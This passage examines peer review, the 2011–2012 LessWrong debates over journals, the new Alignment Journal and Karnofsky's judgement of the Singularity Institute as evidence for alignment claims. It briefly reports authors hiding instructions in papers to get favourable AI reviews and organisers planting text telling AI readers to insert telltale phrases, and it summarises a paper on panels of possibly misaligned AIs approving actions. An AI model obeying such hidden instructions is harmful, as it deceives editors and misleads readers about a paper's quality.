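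Authors aren't especially good judges of their own work either. In 2021 the typical NeurIPS author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about a quarter of papers were accepted. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

### Conferences in 2025 and 2026

Both NeurIPS experiments took place before the recent surge in submissions. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues expect more than 60,000 for ICLR 2027, compared with the 19,525 valid submissions that ICLR (2026) reported for the previous round. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours of experts' time, assuming two hours per review.

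There aren't enough expert reviewers. About a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing team. Those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of the others, though the chairs thought many of them were excellent. For 2027, people who have never published at a major conference in the field can submit only one paper to ICLR without a qualified reviewer among its authors, and nobody can be an author on more than 20. An outsider with a theory of alignment can still submit it, but may not be able to submit a second paper.

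Some reviewers have used AI to write their reviews. The detection company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the organisers didn't want to punish people who had only used AI to tidy their prose. They therefore told area chairs which reviews two detectors had flagged and let them judge the quality. At ICML 2025, some authors hid instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give them good scores.

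In a randomised trial that ICML ran in 2026, Kim and colleagues banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The trial therefore compares the two rules, but it can't show what would happen if reviewers actually stopped using AI.

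Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that, to catch reviewers using AI, the organisers also hid text in the papers they sent out, instructing any AI that read them to include telltale phrases in its review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of their content, because reviewers had broken a no-AI rule they had agreed to.

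AI may also be making reviewers less independent. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems each review raised, then counted how many appeared in more than one review of the same paper. At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews, as a share of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down slightly from 6.12. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. Overlap among unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, possibly in part because the detector missed some AI use. Another approval is weaker evidence if the reviewer consulted the same model as another reviewer.

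Invented references are among the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer only has to look up the cited work. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero checked 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. One cited "John Doe and Jane Smith". At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero sells software for finding invented citations, so it had a reason to publicise them. A fake reference doesn't make a paper's main result false, but it does show that reviewers can miss an error that a quick search would expose. ICLR now searches for invented references automatically and has people check the suspicious ones. In 2026 it rejected every paper with a confirmed fake.

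### If a conference accepted a solution to alignment

In Arbuzov and colleagues' model of NeurIPS, a paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% is accepted 74% of the time, and one from the bottom half 5% of the time. This ratio of about 15 to 1 is close to the 16 to 1 of the invented reviewer in the previous section. If a paper's claim to solve alignment started with a 0.1% chance of being right, acceptance would raise that to about 1.5%.

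Even this is probably too generous, because "quality" in the model means whatever readers agree on, and a paper can rank near the top with a mistake they all overlook. The planted flaw may be a better guide to how often referees catch a well-hidden mistake. If each of three independent referees has a 1 in 79 chance of noticing the mistake, all three will miss it 96% of the time. Acceptance would then raise the odds that the paper is free of that mistake by only about 4%.

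Mistakes in alignment designs can be hard to spot. A referee could have checked every equation in Hibbard's article without noticing what was wrong with the plan. Few referees know alignment well. Some of ICML's 17,886 reviewers in 2026 surely did, but a particular paper might not have reached any of them. An ordinary machine learning referee can judge whether an experiment was fair or a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but may not be able to judge whether those assumptions would hold for a superintelligence.

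Acceptance is more informative when the claim is narrow. If a paper reports that a training method made one model more honest on one test, machine learning referees have the skills to assess it. Readers should check what the accepted paper claims, because its author may describe it more grandly elsewhere.

Rejection is weak evidence too. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one accepted about one in seven of the papers the other rejected, and 427 of the papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. Referees may reject a claimed solution to alignment because it is badly written or because they don't think it belongs at a machine learning conference, and a sound design could have either problem. Such a claim is almost certainly wrong even before review, and rejection makes that only slightly more likely.

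The referees' reports are more useful than the decision. If a referee points to a step that fails, anyone with the necessary knowledge can check that step without knowing who the referee was. A report that objects only that the topic is uninteresting leaves the claim about as likely to be true as before. ICLR makes its reviews public, along with rejected papers and their authors' names, so anyone who hears that it rejected a claimed solution to alignment can read why.

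## The dispute over journals, from the Singularity Institute to the Alignment Journal

In 2011, when the Singularity Institute was more than ten years old, Luke Muehlhauser pointed out on LessWrong that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals and urged it to start publishing in them. Muehlhauser had recently quit an IT job to work on Friendly AI, and he became the institute's executive director later that year. People in the field argued about whether to publish in journals for the next fifteen years, and in October 2026 a journal for alignment research opened for submissions.

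### Muehlhauser on both sides

Muehlhauser had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic field closest to Friendly AI, and thought it was still behind where Yudkowsky had been in 2001. He partly blamed the institute. Its researchers worked faster because they didn't read hundreds of mostly useless papers, but academics couldn't build on ideas that nobody had explained in their journals or their vocabulary. He expected journal articles to impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult, and save its staff from repeatedly answering basic questions, such as why programmers shouldn't just tell an AI to maximise human happiness. The articles might also attract capable outsiders, who could help with the problem or find mistakes in the institute's answers.

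Yudkowsky was doubtful, and asked whether somebody would have to write a second essay for people who actually wanted to understand the ideas, after such a paper had let academics discuss them "without losing face". Muehlhauser replied that he found ordinary academic philosophy easier to follow than Yudkowsky's writing.

Muehlhauser soon posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He gave four reasons, and commenters replied to each.

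His first argument, about attention, was that work on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more influence than the journal versions. One commenter gave a good example. A philosophy student at Rutgers had just named three inspirations for a doctoral dissertation, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI*. But someone else pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably gone on to appear in journals, so an author can publish in both places.

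Muehlhauser also thought journal articles took too much time, money and expertise. A commenter replied that the institute's online articles took a lot of work too, so only the extra work of adapting them for a journal should count against publishing there.

The third complaint was about obstacles to publishing, including biased reviewers and journals' dislike of new ideas. One reply was that addressing referees' criticisms often turns a pretty good paper into a really good one. But a commenter looked up how long several journals took to publish and found that the average was well over a year.

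Finally, Muehlhauser thought it was easier to work with academics who already knew how to get published, as the institute's Carl Shulman was doing. Someone objected that if Shulman was a co-author, the institute was publishing in journals after all. But most of the papers named him only in the acknowledgements.

Muehlhauser declined to argue the four points at greater length. In June 2012 he linked to both of his posts and said he no longer agreed with either. He didn't say why, but by then he was defending papers again, for somewhat different reasons.

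### The argument of 2012

That month another LessWrong contributor argued that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI and listed eleven objections. Muehlhauser answered nearly all of them.

The two mostly agreed about delay. A paper takes months to write and more months to publish, while an essay posted on LessWrong may get comments within hours. Muehlhauser said nobody was waiting for papers. The institute posted its finished papers online without waiting for the publisher, and its researchers also discussed ideas in person. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon of the institute and Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. They had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. The critic thought this showed that papers weren't useful to them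 for discussion, since otherwise they would have fewer conversations and write more papers.

But the critic also admitted that conversations leave no record for others to look up. If the case for an approach depends on background that four people share and nobody has written up, a stranger can't check it.

They disagreed more about readership. The critic complained that journals charged outsiders $30 or more per article and that hardly anyone read them. Muehlhauser replied that the institute and Bostrom put their papers on their own websites for free, where far more people read them than in the journals. The critic then asked why they bothered with journals at all. Other commenters suggested that academics would rather cite a journal article than a web page. One reader said that a PDF put him off nearly as much as a paywall. Muehlhauser had asked his typesetters what web versions would cost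 and decided that the institute couldn't justify the expense yet.

The critic also thought that academia weeds out people with unusual ideas, and that referees who can see an author's name favour prestigious universities. An experimental psychologist in the thread defended the weeding as a necessary protection against crackpots, but thought academics would do it better if they knew how common crackpots were. Muehlhauser wasn't worried, because plenty of journals might take the institute's papers and it could always try another. The critic knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to publish one piece of work. Muehlhauser answered that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, whereas the institute's researchers could refuse to spend 30 hours on revisions that didn't improve a paper.

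This freedom is good for authors, but it makes acceptance less informative for readers, who seldom learn how many journals rejected a paper first. Take the invented reviewer from earlier, who approves 80% of sound designs and 5% of unsound ones, and suppose an author can try up to five such reviewers. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, at least one will almost certainly approve a sound design, but there is also a 23% chance that at least one will approve an unsound design. An approval then multiplies the odds that the design is sound by only about 4, compared with 16 when the author gets a single try.

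Muehlhauser's best argument for papers was that he had to write them clearly, organising the argument and giving references so that people could check each part. Readers of a long online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references. The critic replied that anyone could write a careful blog post with references. Muehlhauser thought this was harder than it sounded, and said that Yudkowsky in particular found that kind of work very difficult. He also argued that anyone who was going to do the work anyway might as well submit the result to a journal.

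He also wanted to reach busy experts. Famous scientists receive a few supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month, and they often ask whether a work has passed peer review before reading further. Muehlhauser thought these experts would be much more likely to read a newer paper from the institute, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, than *Creating Friendly AI*, which looked more like the work of a crank. The critic suspected that most people who cited the lack of peer review would otherwise have found another reason, and asked who had actually come to the field through papers. Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny, who had both read Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", and said there were others he didn't have permission to name. A commenter added that Bostrom's papers had made him a lot more interested too, mainly because they were clear and self-contained,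 and partly because they had passed review.

Most of this argument was about how to spread the institute's ideas, and very little about whether they were right. When the critic asked Muehlhauser what the papers were for, he mentioned attracting clever people, saving time on explanations, gaining credibility, showing that the institute could do serious research, and writing more clearly. He didn't mention finding out whether the institute was wrong, although in 2011 he had hoped that journals would bring useful criticism. He said he hadn't even thought to list original research. So a reader in 2012 could learn something about the institute's priorities from its decision to start publishing papers, but not much about whether it could build a Friendly AI.

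### What references do for a reader

Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the main statement of the collective volition proposal, as an example of what goes wrong without references. The paper cites nothing, although philosophers had discussed its subject for centuries.

The paper describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess box A, but the diamond is in box B. You will choose A, but in a sense you want B, and Yudkowsky called this sense your "volition". Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had a precise vocabulary for this. In their terms, the diamond is your end, the box is only a means to it, and an "informed desire" is what you would want if you knew all the facts.

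Yudkowsky then "extrapolated" people's volition, a word that Muehlhauser found covered two different ideas. Telling you where the diamond is corrects a mistake without changing your goal. But Yudkowsky also wanted to know what people would wish for if they had "grown up farther together", and growing up can change what someone wants for its own sake. Few people would mind a machine that corrected their mistake about the boxes, but it is much harder to defend one that acts on the desires they would have had after a different life. A reader who has accepted the first idea may not notice that the paper has moved on to the second. A philosophy referee would probably have asked Yudkowsky to distinguish them.

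References also show readers what is new. In 2004 only about two dozen works dealt with how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically, so a survey would not have taken long. If an author cites none of them, readers have to work out whether the author has answered the known objections or never heard of them. One commenter thought that getting papers published would be excellent discipline for Yudkowsky, and that progress would slow a lot if everyone who felt sufficiently talented were free to ignore earlier work.

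A missing bibliography doesn't make an argument wrong. Muehlhauser thought neuroscience strongly supported Yudkowsky's view that human wishes are complicated, but readers couldn't have learned about that support from the paper.

Citations have a different use, which is to help ideas spread. One commenter said that people who survey a small field have to find the relevant papers and "at least pretend to have read" them. Another thought that once an idea had entered the academic literature, it could spread there without the institute's help. That is a good reason for an author to want citations, but a wrong idea can spread in the same way.

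### Calls for a journal in 2021 and for more papers in 2023

By 2021 the big machine learning conferences were accepting some safety papers, but important theoretical work was still hard to publish there. *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a forum post from that year, proposed a new journal with an editor from each of the main research groups and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one referee for each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would explain how their work helped to align AI and write a separate document on its information hazards, meaning any harm that could come from spreading it. The journal would publish the reviews. Reviewing would not be anonymous, because people in such a small field could guess who the reviewers were.

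The proposer's main complaint was that the only real peer review of this kind of research took place in comments on private Google documents. Readers couldn't see the comments, and could only guess from an author's acknowledgements whether anyone knowledgeable had looked at the work. Newcomers who didn't know the right people got no such comments.

Several commenters thought a journal would do more harm than good. A new journal would have little prestige, and one commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as probably not worth reading. Safety papers were quickly gaining ground at the big conferences, where about ten had appeared the previous year, and their authors would go on to review other people's papers. A separate journal might cut the field off from mainstream AI just as it was starting to gain acceptance there. One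 commenter advised waiting another year and a half to three years, until there was more good work than the conferences would accept and enough professors to give a journal some status.

Others doubted that peer review was worth having. A physicist said the only useful comment a referee had ever made on his papers pointed out a typo in an equation. Someone else said that people worried about AI risk often choose a subject because academics neglect it and move on when it becomes respectable, so a journal would offer academic prestige to people who avoid prestigious subjects. People also suggested writing a textbook, setting up a review system on the Alignment Forum, and paying reviewers. Nobody started the journal at the time.

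In 2023 David Krueger, a machine learning academic, urged alignment researchers to write for existing academic communities, and suggested that funders might have to insist on it. He also offered a cynical explanation for why so few did. Researchers who don't publish face less competition, because anyone interested has to talk to them and nobody more skilled refutes their work. Commenters found this unconvincing, because anyone could follow a link to the Alignment Forum. A simpler explanation was that formatting papers and dealing with referees is boring.

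The best objection came from a commenter who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He thought that getting work into a machine learning conference could halve the amount of research some people did. He used ideas from neuroscience and was fairly sure that blogging and talking to neuroscientists had made his work better known among them than journal articles would have. Sometimes, after he had read a published paper closely, its author told him that he might be the first person to do so, apart from collaborators and referees.

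A researcher who wrote for both journals and forums replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so authors will probably publish too little even when they judge their own interests correctly. He also thought that referees would quickly demolish a lot of forum work because it repeats research that the author has never heard of. An outsider pointed to people on the same forum who were applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried it before. Muehlhauser had made much the same criticism of Yudkowsky eleven years earlier. Neither side had figures for how much effort was being wasted.

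### Why the founders wanted another venue

The physicist Jess Riedel and the machine learning researcher Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors of the Alignment Journal, which published detailed plans in April 2026. They had found problems with every existing venue for alignment research. Traditional journals are slow and expensive, and their editors seldom know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster, but they put too much weight on short-term performance and draw on a limited pool of rushed and poorly motivated reviewers. Workshops filter papers badly, and a workshop paper does little for an academic career. Forum posts appear at once, but usually only the most popular get close attention from experts.

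Outside alignment, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) has come to a similar view of conference reviewing. It used to take submissions once a year, through a conference deadline. Organisers had to assign all the reviewers at once, so they often chose them for availability rather than expertise. In October 2026 the journal began taking submissions all year round so that editors could choose more suitable reviewers.

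The Alignment Journal also takes papers at any time. Authors can suggest reviewers, but editors will usually invite only one of them. The journal also announces submissions publicly so that other researchers can volunteer to review them. The editors want reviewers from neighbouring fields too, because they may not share the blind spots of people who learned alignment from the same essays.

### What a review would cost

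The April plans expected to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each. They gave this formula as a possible starting point:

Payment = ($100 + $20 per page) × quality + $100 for each week early + $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

"Quality" is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. The deadline is four weeks. The reviewer abstract is a short public assessment that appears with the paper. In the founders' example, a 20-page paper has a base of $500. A reviewer who sends an ordinary report a week early gets $600. A reviewer who sends an excellent report two weeks early gets $1,000 plus $200, and the abstract brings the total to $1,500.

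The founders thought it would be reasonable to spend about $3,000 on checking each paper properly. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so checking would add a few per cent to the cost.

The page count used to set reviewers' pay leaves out appendices, which matters a lot for claims that rest on a proof. A reviewer would earn nothing extra for a 40-page proof in an appendix unless an editor judged the whole report excellent. The founders have considered adjusting the count for long appendices. Long documents are also a problem, since one ordinary review of the roughly 280-page *Creating Friendly AI* would cost $5,700 at this rate, before any cap.

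They had already tried offering to pay reviewers at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. The rate was $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing the abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, or about $850 per paper including the abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond after the conference. It is hard to tell how much the offer of money helped, because reviewers also had a conference deadline to meet and there was no unpaid group for comparison. When the founders described the trial in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked their opinion of it.

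The journal's founders expect some problems with paying reviewers. Reviewers may resent an editor's judgement of their work or suspect that favourable reports pay better, and editors may be generous to their friends. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let reviewers send it to a charity. The founders say they will change or drop the payments if they do more harm than good.

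### A public assessment of each accepted paper

The reviewer abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary, may be more useful to readers than the decision. After the discussion between authors and reviewers, one reviewer writes a few paragraphs on what the paper does, how it relates to earlier work, where it is weak and who should read it. The ODYSSEY instructions told reviewers to describe weaknesses in detail. Authors don't have to agree with the summary, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't get it changed.

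One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Abram Demski, concerned a decision theory that might have no reason to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, wrote that the paper's theorems rely on strong assumptions that readers should examine carefully, including that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. He added that readers who wanted surprising mathematics might be disappointed, because the paper's value lay in clarifying concepts. Readers could not have learned any of this from the conference's acceptance alone. For a claimed solution to alignment, a summary like Herrmann's could state that the proof is correct and then name the assumption that a superintelligence might violate.

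Under the April plans, the discussion stays private and reviewers are anonymous during it. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes their names by default, and they can choose whether to sign the summary. The founders hope that privacy will make reviewers frank and that publicity will discourage lazy work. But a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected may never be identified. Rejected papers get no summary, so outsiders may notice that a paper was under review and never appeared, without learning why. ICLR's public reviews are more helpful in that case.

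The Alignment Journal allows reviewers and authors to use AI, but it intends to show reviewers an AI-written report only after they have submitted their own, so that they don't all start from the same list of problems. Its plans cite a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. About 47% said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed something humans would have caught. The AI was poor at judging whether a paper was important. An AI reviewer may therefore be better at finding an error in a proof than at noticing that the proof addresses the wrong problem.

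### What has happened so far

The journal first invited a few authors to submit. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could. The journal's homepage that day listed four papers under review and no published ones. Two had no reviewers yet, one had one of the two it needed, and one had two of the three it needed. Nobody can yet say how often the journal's reviewers catch mistakes, or whether they are more consistent than the committees at NeurIPS.

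The Alignment Journal has people who know the subject. Its eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe AI. Its seven advisers include Christiano and Marcus Hutter, whose 2005 book described the general problem behind Hibbard's mistake, though advisers don't normally handle papers. The founders favour a fairly modest standard for acceptance and plan to give awards to the best work. If they keep to that standard, acceptance alone should not impress readers much.

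### Which claimed solutions it would review

The Alignment Journal's three main criteria are that a paper must be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The paper's main claim should still matter if a reader ignores any particular AI model, dataset or test. A theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" qualifies. Authors must mention serious doubts prominently, in the abstract if necessary.

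*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the papers already under review, offers a guarantee well suited to peer review. An AI proposes an action, and a panel of other AIs, any of which might be misaligned, votes on it. Each member approves if the action would serve its own goals better than a fixed fallback plan would. Suppose the human's gain over the fallback from any proposal equals a weighted sum of the members' gains, with no negative weights, plus an amount that is never negative. Then if every member gains, the human can't lose, so a unanimous vote is safe even though no single member can be trusted. To tolerate some number of objections, the same condition must hold after removing any group of that many members. Reviewers can check this reasoning line by line, but it is harder to determine whether a panel of real AIs would ever meet the condition.

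A modern equivalent of Hibbard's 2001 plan might be precise enough to reach reviewers. Yudkowsky's objection to it might do better, because the Alignment Journal particularly seeks counterexamples, impossibility proofs and refutations of published results. It would even consider a failed attempt to express an idea mathematically, if the author can explain why it failed. Few other venues reward an author for showing that a proposed solution doesn't work.

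Editors will reject many other claims without sending them to reviewers, including essays that set out a research programme without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The LessWrong proposer with "a bunch of research notes" would therefore have had to develop one of them into such a contribution first. The journal is also unlikely to review work on AI governance for now, which would probably exclude the political half of Hibbard's 2003 critique.

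Editors will also decline training methods that lack a principled explanation and are supported mainly by their performance. This makes sense for a journal about theory, but a workable approach to alignment could be a method that nobody fully understands, which its inventors would have to send to a machine learning conference instead.

Authors must also post a preprint under their own names in one of five public repositories, such as arXiv or PhilPapers, though the journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't take. A forum post alone isn't enough. In 2023, commenters under Krueger's post reported that arXiv's moderators had rejected some forum posts hastily reformatted as papers, so an outsider's paper may be rejected before any alignment expert has seen it. The rule also lets reviewers find out who wrote a paper, which was one of the critic's complaints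 about journals in 2012. An author who wants to keep a design private can't submit it, so outsiders have to judge the claim mostly by what they know of the author.

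## Reputation, endorsements and past achievement as evidence

A reader who can't check a technical claim, or can't see the work behind it, can still consider what its author has achieved and who vouches for them, as most people do when choosing a surgeon. In 2011 and 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell judged the Singularity Institute partly by its record and its supporters, and the two sides argued publicly about whether that was fair.

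Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But in the February 2011 interview he said he knew too little about AI research for his own intuitions to matter much, so he looked at what better-informed people did. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with them for much the same reasons he did.

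### The argument from achievement

Karnofsky also saw little in the institute's record that he would call impressive, meaning something that many people have tried to do and few have managed. It had little to show in the way of patents or successful products, and its publications were in philosophy, which he thought had doubtful relevance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People with rare insight and ability can usually turn them into achievements that outsiders recognise.
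2. The institute claimed that its people had rare insight.
3. It had few such achievements.

The people at the Singularity Institute probably didn't have the insight that Friendly AI requires. Karnofsky wanted the institute to test its claims against something other than its own intuitions, though he didn't think that anyone needed a patent to build a Friendly AI.

The strength of this argument depends on how often insightful groups have no impressive achievements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of insightful groups have one after ten years, compared with 10% of other groups. Having none then cuts a group's odds of being insightful to a third of what they were, because 30% divided by 90% is a third. But if half of each kind of group never try for such achievements, 65% of the insightful groups and 95% of the others have none, and the odds only fall to about two thirds of what they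 were. It therefore matters a lot whether the institute had tried.

The institute's representatives didn't claim a better record than Karnofsky gave them. They said it was thin partly because they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have become popular, but he decided it was the wrong problem to work on. Good researchers do drop projects for better ones, but an outsider can't easily distinguish them from people who can't finish anything. Karnofsky accepted the explanation and said he would keep waiting for results.

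The same difficulty came up years later in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. Someone writing for MIRI admitted that its past gave outsiders little help in judging its future projects, because these would be unlike anything it had tried before. A recent book was a partial exception, since it at least showed that MIRI could succeed at something new.

The institute also thought some achievements would be dangerous. It wanted a Friendly AI to exist before an unfriendly one, and publishing general advances in AI could help the wrong people build theirs first. If that is right, a group with real insight will look less productive than it is. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas, such as speech recognition and translation, where the institute could prove itself and make money. The institute disagreed, and its caution looks better in hindsight. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer,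 the design behind today's large language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation.

Still, the danger can only excuse a lack of achievements that would help someone build an AI. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, had an idea for a project without that risk. He wanted to bring together recognised experts to make sense of research on practical subjects such as diet, partly to demonstrate the institute's competence.

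Finally, the representatives said they were already trying to publish in academic journals, as one way of testing themselves. They were more or less accepting Karnofsky's first premise and asking for more time. By May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the new executive director, expected more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined. He had a dozen more papers in preparation, and planned to put in only 5% to 20% of the hours himself and leave the rest to remote collaborators. Papers produced this way would show that he could organise research, but they would be weaker evidence that the institute's own staff had rare insight.

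Demanding recognised achievements can also change what a group works on. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI representative gave several reasons for concentrating on technical research, including that academics responded to it much better than to strategy work.

### Rationality and management

In his 2012 post, Karnofsky questioned the institute's confidence in its own judgement. It hoped to develop a theory of Friendliness and build an AI before anyone else did, and it was setting up a separate group to teach people to think more rationally. Supporters pointed him to Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. Karnofsky had read most of them and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that the writer could play. He thought success, such as a thriving business or a prestigious award,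 would be better evidence.

*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, which Muehlhauser published that July, argued that rationality is only a weak predictor of success and that inheriting a billion dollars would help more. Karnofsky thought rationality was a strong predictor among people as privileged as most of the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser replied that the studies showing a weak effect were of privileged Westerners. But a commenter pointed out that such studies mostly test for textbook errors, such as letting a random number sway an estimate, and these may not be the errors that ruin people's plans.

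Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's people, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality. That undermines the grander version of the institute's claim, but they could still have had insight into one particular problem, which doesn't require good judgement about everything. Yudkowsky's 2003 objection to Hibbard's plan was a success of this kind, and nobody looking for patents or profits would have found it.

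The institute's management was easier to judge. In 2009 thieves took $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget, and Muehlhauser later said they were two former employees. Karnofsky considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls. Muehlhauser was in some ways harsher. When he started as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. After he took charge, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Many of his early reforms, such as a donor database and a strategic plan, came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits.

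A commenter argued that planning is partly the same skill in every field, so the institute's poor record counted against its ability to choose the right research. Yudkowsky replied that choosing good mathematical problems is a different skill from managing a nonprofit, and that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. The commenter was partly right, but many good mathematicians would be very bad at running an office. The missing money gave donors good reason to hesitate, but it was weak evidence about whether the institute could work out how to keep an AI's goals stable.

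Karnofsky complained more broadly that the institute avoided feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. It could meet goals in its plans, such as designing a new website or publishing more papers, without getting any closer to a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself where it could. But it was forecasting 30 years ahead, and he thought commercial products would mostly be a distraction.

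Karnofsky replied that a broad mission calls for a more impressive team. Donors can check whether a group has made progress on designing a provably safe goal for an AI, but they have to trust its people much more if it promises to do whatever reduces the risk from AI. Another commenter asked what achievements would satisfy him, and how likely a group with such achievements was to appear within five or ten years. The question was fair because a standard that nobody in a field can meet doesn't help donors choose within that field, but Karnofsky was comparing the institute with every organisation that asks for donations.

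### What the endorsers endorsed

In the 2011 interview, the institute named its two most impressive supporters. Peter Thiel, an investor, had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the previous year. According to the institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, had found nobody, and was now a donor.

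This is a second-hand story from an organisation that benefited from it. Still, Tallinn had looked for reasons to say no, which is more than most famous supporters do. How much his search shows depends on how well the people he asked knew the subject. Several days of asking should have turned up any obvious flaw if many experts had studied the institute's ideas, but if hardly anyone had, he would probably have found nothing even if the ideas were wrong. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the AI developers he talked to were usually unaware of the safety issues, so the search was fairly weak evidence.

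Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind, and they spoke by phone in May 2011. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Karnofsky first asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He said that, as a lifelong programmer, he could vouch that its staff were very intelligent and immersed in the subject. He wanted them to try to build safety tools, such as hidden tripwires that would shut down a misbehaving AI. He said that asking them for commercial products as well was like requiring the cure for a terminal disease to have some other use.

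Tallinn was therefore endorsing the question and the people who had raised it, without claiming they had an answer. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted even the question, because he suspected that "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

Karnofsky and Tallinn went on arguing by email for six weeks. Karnofsky imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps, predicting the results of possible actions and recommending one, but not carrying anything out. He called this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, and thought it would make most of the institute's work unnecessary. Tallinn summed up what he took Karnofsky to believe: the first human-level AI would almost certainly be such a tool, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the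 chance of all three being true at less than 10%. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view but was close enough.

These emails were more useful than the endorsement because they let other people examine the disagreement. Karnofsky said he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who should know better than he did.

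Karnofsky was less impressed by the other famous names. By 2012 supporters were also citing Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had seen no public statement by Kurzweil or Thiel agreeing with the institute's specific views. He had watched both men speak at its annual conference and thought they probably disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is odd for someone who expects AI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. They might have supported the institute simply because they liked the conference. Yudkowsky's remark that Kurzweil's obvious solution was to merge humans with AIs suggests that Karnofsky was right about Kurzweil.

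Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get any. If so, their absence was weaker evidence than Karnofsky had supposed. Muehlhauser also pointed out that the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work, but did not cover the much larger academic field of machine ethics. The textbook was good evidence that some AI experts took the problem seriously, but not that the institute could solve it.

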